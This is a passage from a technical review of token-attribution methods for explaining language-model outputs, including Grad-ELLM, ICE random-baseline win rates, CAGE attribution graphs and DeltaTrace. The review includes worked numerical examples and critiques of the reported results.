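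If the gradient w is (2, −1), a token with value vector (1, 0.5) and attention weight 0.4 scores 0.4 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.6. The attention weight determines how much of the token's value vector is added to the attention output, and the gradient determines whether that contribution raises the logit. The score is gradient × input applied to this contribution, with negative results set to zero. The method adds up the scores from several layers.

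Huang and Chan also replace λᵢ with the similarity that softmax takes as input, rescaled to between 0 and 1, because softmax tends to concentrate attention on a few tokens. This change spreads the scores more evenly, which helps explain why Grad-ELLM kept 62 tokens in the original test. It also means the weights are no longer the ones the model used.

Grad-ELLM is fast because it propagates the gradient back only as far as the attention layer. It takes 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 0.63 for the plain gradient, 6.45 for integrated gradients and 45 for value zeroing. Its disadvantage, which Bastings and Filippova raised about attention, is that a high score identifies a position, not necessarily the word there.

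Grad-ELLM's lead in comprehensiveness is also unreliable. On Llama, it depends on the yes-or-no questions, which produce values around 2, meaning that removing some tokens changed the output more than removing all of them. Without that dataset, attention and value zeroing average 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM beats DeepLIFT by only 0.003. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers that did best on these same tests for each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. That choice could easily account for a lead this small.

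In another version of the test, the model reuses the attention weights from the intact text, so removing a token can't redirect attention elsewhere. In this version, the plain gradient beats both attention and Grad-ELLM on sufficiency for both models. The ranking therefore depends on how text is removed, even when the amount of text is equalised.

### Win rates against random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, study that dependence directly. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, remove the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives:

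retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with the full text − score with empty input)

They then do the same with 50 random token sets of the same size. The *win rate* is the percentage of those random sets that retain less than the explanation's set. Because all the sets are the same size, a method can't raise its win rate by keeping more text.

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, and empty text a score of 0.50. Attention picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those words left, the score is 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty-text score, compared with 0.28 for the full text. Retention is therefore 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%. If this retention is higher than that of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

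Besides deleting the other words, Basu and Chakraborty also use *retrieval infill*, which replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset after filtering out tokens that give away a label. The example becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score falls to 0.61, and the win rate drops to 68%, although the explanation hasn't changed.

They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per English dataset. These are some of the win rates, where 50% is roughly chance:

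| Model and task | Explanation | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Same | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 base, whether one sentence follows from another | Gradient | 97.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

On the sentence-pair task with Llama 3.2, attention narrowly beat the gradient under deletion but lost by about 41 points under infill. This 44-point drop for attention was the most extreme case. On short texts, the median gap between deletion and infill was 1.7 points, and switching between them moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that the researchers use for positive evidence. On long reviews, infill usually gave higher win rates, probably because deleting 80% of a long review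 leaves text that barely resembles a review.

Masking, a third option, replaces words with an unknown-word token. On short film reviews, it lowered GPT-2's win rates from 59.8% to 12.9% for attention and from 52.8% to 22.0% for the gradient. The researchers set masking aside for models like GPT-2 because it produces degenerate output. That seems reasonable, but infill also produces text that isn't normal English, such as "gorgeous a seductive an", because it preserves the length of the text but not its grammar.

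Gradients did worse than attention overall. Under deletion, 14 of the 28 gradient results on English were below 50%, compared with 4 of the 28 attention results. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 results "anti-faithful" and report that these gradients often favoured function words at the start of the sentence. But some of the 18, such as 49.6% and 48.7%, are consistent with random scores, whose average over 500 texts would typically differ from 50% by about 1.3 points.

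Some exceptions favor the gradient. For LFM2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, the win rate on French film reviews was 73.4% for the gradient and 59.6% for attention. A win rate of 73.4% means that the top fifth of tokens by gradient retained more of the prediction than 73.4% of equally large random sets did. It doesn't measure how much more they retained, so a method that beats every random set only slightly still gets 100%.

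Even this result depends on the share of tokens kept. When the researchers varied that share, LFM2's French win rates were 66.9% for the gradient and 64.0% for attention with the top 20% of tokens, but 60.2% and 76.6% with the top 10%. The French figures are therefore weak evidence that gradients suit this model better.

The wording of the prompt also matters. For GPT-2 on the sentence-pair task, the gradient's win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts. But GPT-2 was right only 31% to 34% of the time on this task, which has three possible answers. It was evidently guessing, so there may be little in the text that explains its answers.

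Random baselines are useful even for models whose gradients outsiders cannot compute. Basu and Chakraborty used them to test sentences in the written reasoning of ten large commercial and open models, and compared the results with a standard measure that reports only how much the output changes. The two methods disagreed in 53 of 120 comparisons, and the standard measure was the more favourable one in 49 of those. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on commonsense questions, the standard score was 0.95 out of 1, but the win rate against the random baseline was 19%, because removing almost any sentences would have changed the output that much.

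### Passing influence through generated reasoning

Most of these tests concern a one-word answer. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the last sentence may depend on the prompt mainly through the sentences in between. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that existing methods miss this. Those methods score each generated token against the prompt, discard its scores for earlier generated tokens, and add up the rows that belong to the answer. Walker and Ewetz call this *row attribution*. Their alternative, CAGE, works as follows:

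1. Use any existing method to score each generated token against everything before it, including the model's own earlier words. Average the scores within sentences to get one number per pair of sentences.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each row by its total, so that the weights on a generated sentence's sources add up to 1.
4. Start from the sentence to explain. Whenever some of its weight falls on an earlier generated sentence, pass that weight on to the earlier sentence's own sources, in proportion to their weights.
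5. Continue until all the weight has reached the prompt.

Take an invented problem with three prompt sentences. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10".

| | "Ana has 3 boxes." | "Each holds 4 pens." | "She gives away 2 pens." | "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for "3 × 4 = 12" | 2 | 2 | −1 | – |
| Weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Scores for "12 − 2 = 10" | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
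| Weights | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Row attribution ignores the last column. It gives the three prompt sentences 25%, 0% and 75% of the credit for the answer, so the four pens per box seem irrelevant. CAGE passes the 0.6 back through the multiplication, which adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to each of the first two sentences. The three sentences then get 40%, 30% and 30% of the credit.

For a whole text, let A be the matrix of weights. A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, A³ the influence that passes through two, and so on. The total is

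A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward in the text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets. MorehopQA contains questions that require combining several facts, Facts contains requests to repeat some of the statements in a list, and Math contains word problems. Walker and Ewetz replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the original output. A smaller area under the resulting probability curve is better. The average relative reduction in this area with CAGE was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math, and CAGE improved on row attribution in every comparison.

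Two of the five base methods use gradients: integrated gradients, and the product of integrated gradients with attention weights. The other three replace parts of the text. One measures the fall in the output's log-probability, another (context length probing) measures the change in the whole probability distribution, and the third (ReAGent) takes replacements from a second language model. Averaging the published results separately for each base method shows where the gains come from:

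| Base method | Uses gradients | MorehopQA and Facts, 8B models | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 7% | 8% |
| Attention × integrated gradients | Yes | 5% | 8% |
| Context length probing | No | 4% | 9% |
| ReAGent | No | 18% | 29% |
| Perturbation | No | 18% | 26% |

The gradient methods improve about half as much as the overall average. On MorehopQA, integrated gradients with CAGE still did worse than perturbation without CAGE on both 8B models. That comparison favors perturbation, because perturbation scores sentences by replacing them with end-of-sequence tokens, as the test does.

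A second measure, *coverage*, uses the Math problems with irrelevant sentences added. It counts a relevant prompt sentence as covered if its share of the credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. Average coverage rose by 40%, but again mostly for the methods without gradients. With integrated gradients it rose on two of the four models, from 0.55 to 0.64 and from 0.38 to 0.41, and fell slightly on the other two. The measure assumes that every relevant sentence matters about equally, which may not be true for the model, because one missing number can be easier to guess than another.

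*Tokengeist* (2026) supports tracing influence in stages. Its method works backward through the turns of a conversation with an AI agent. When the base scores were average attention weights, this raised the share of true sources found on one benchmark from 18% to 87%. The share rose from 39.8% to 76.5% with a base method that only compares the meanings of texts, without looking inside the model. So most of the benefit seems to come from the tracing, and the results provide little evidence for or against any particular way of scoring. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends staged tracing to models that reason about images.

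CAGE's arithmetic relies on some strong assumptions. If one prompt sentence leads the model to write "12" and another leads it to write "pens" in the same generated sentence, a later step that uses only the number will pass credit back to both. CAGE also divides each row by its total, so a sentence the model would have written regardless of the prompt still passes on its full weight. Finally, it replaces negative scores with zero, which removes evidence against the answer.

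Walker and Ewetz defend the last two choices by testing CAGE without them on 100 questions. For perturbation with Qwen 3 8B, the area was 0.241 with row attribution, 0.186 with full CAGE and 0.212 without the division by totals. For attention × integrated gradients, it was 0.351 with the division and 0.346 without. The division clearly helps perturbation, but these results are no evidence that it helps the gradient-based scores.

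### Faithful to which change

ICE can give the same explanation a win rate of 86.4% and one of 42.6%, which is puzzling if faithfulness is a single property. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines it relative to a model, a set of interventions (allowed changes to the input or to the model's internal variables) and a tolerance. An explanation is faithful in this sense if it meets two conditions:

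- *Agreement*: the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance.
- *Validity*: the model's training covered inputs or internal states like those the interventions produce.

Suppose gradient × input gives "gorgeous" a score of 0.8, and the tolerance is 0.1. Shrinking the word's embedding by 1% should lower the logit by 0.008. If the logit actually falls by 0.0079, the score agrees with that intervention. If masking the word lowers the logit by only 0.3, the same score is off by 0.5 and fails. Under this definition, whether a heatmap is faithful depends on which change is being tested. The two ICE results describe different interventions, so they don't contradict each other.

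The paper argues that gradients fail the agreement condition for the changes people care about, because a local slope need not predict the effect of removing or replacing a word. Ordinary training doesn't push a model to be roughly linear over changes that large, and a user can't tell from the gradient how far the linear approximation holds.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a similar problem with saturation. Part of its remedy is to include curvature, or second derivatives. In the e² example, the curvature term adds 4 to the −4 predicted from the slope, giving the correct change of 0. But where a function is completely flat at the input, the second derivative is zero too, so HETA also measures what happens when it masks tokens.

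A defender of gradients can first point out that the validity condition also excludes zero embeddings and other common stand-ins for a missing word, as the paper acknowledges. The paper comes from a company, Guide Labs, and presents the company's own model, which learned to handle masked tokens in training. For any other model, the obvious valid intervention is to replace a word so that the text remains ordinary English. The definition doesn't settle whether gradients predict the effects of such replacements, but researchers can measure this for each model.

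One such measurement is encouraging, though it tested a different intervention. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) took one token in a model's written reasoning, scaled down its internal vector at one layer, and compared the resulting fall in the answer's log-probability with the first-order prediction. The median result was within about 10% of the prediction. The test covered eight solutions to maths problems by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and only the quarter of tokens and layers with the largest effects. A median can also hide many large errors. Still, the result suggests that the straight-line approximation can hold for quite large changes inside a network, though it is weak evidence about changing a word at the input.

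The agreement condition may also be stricter than a user needs. A score that is always double a word's actual effect fails any strict tolerance but still ranks the words perfectly. On BERT, the gradient norm found nearly all the planted shortcut words, although it predicts neither the size nor the direction of a word's effect. With a good ranking, a user can choose which words to investigate and then measure their effects by editing the text.

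*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps back-propagation but changes the slopes. It runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. The backward pass then uses each operation's *secant* slope, which is the change in its output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. In the saturation example, the secant slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives the full output change of 1.

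When an operation multiplies two quantities that both change, such as an attention weight and a value vector, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. The token scores then add up exactly to the change in the response's log-probability. The response includes the reasoning as well as the answer, so one set of scores covers every generated token. Computing the scores requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

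Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B using deletion tests, where lower scores are better. DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems it scored 0.232, compared with 0.368 for AttnLRP and 0.380 for perturbation. On MoreHopQA it scored 0.070, compared with 0.286 for AttnLRP and 0.249 for perturbation.

The total of DeltaTrace's scores is exact only for replacing all the chosen tokens at once. Suppose the model's output is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1, and the reference value of each is 0. DeltaTrace gives each input a score of 0.5, and the total of 1 is correct. But setting either input alone to 0 also lowers the output by 1, twice that input's score. To find out what one sentence contributed, a user would still have to remove it and run the model again.
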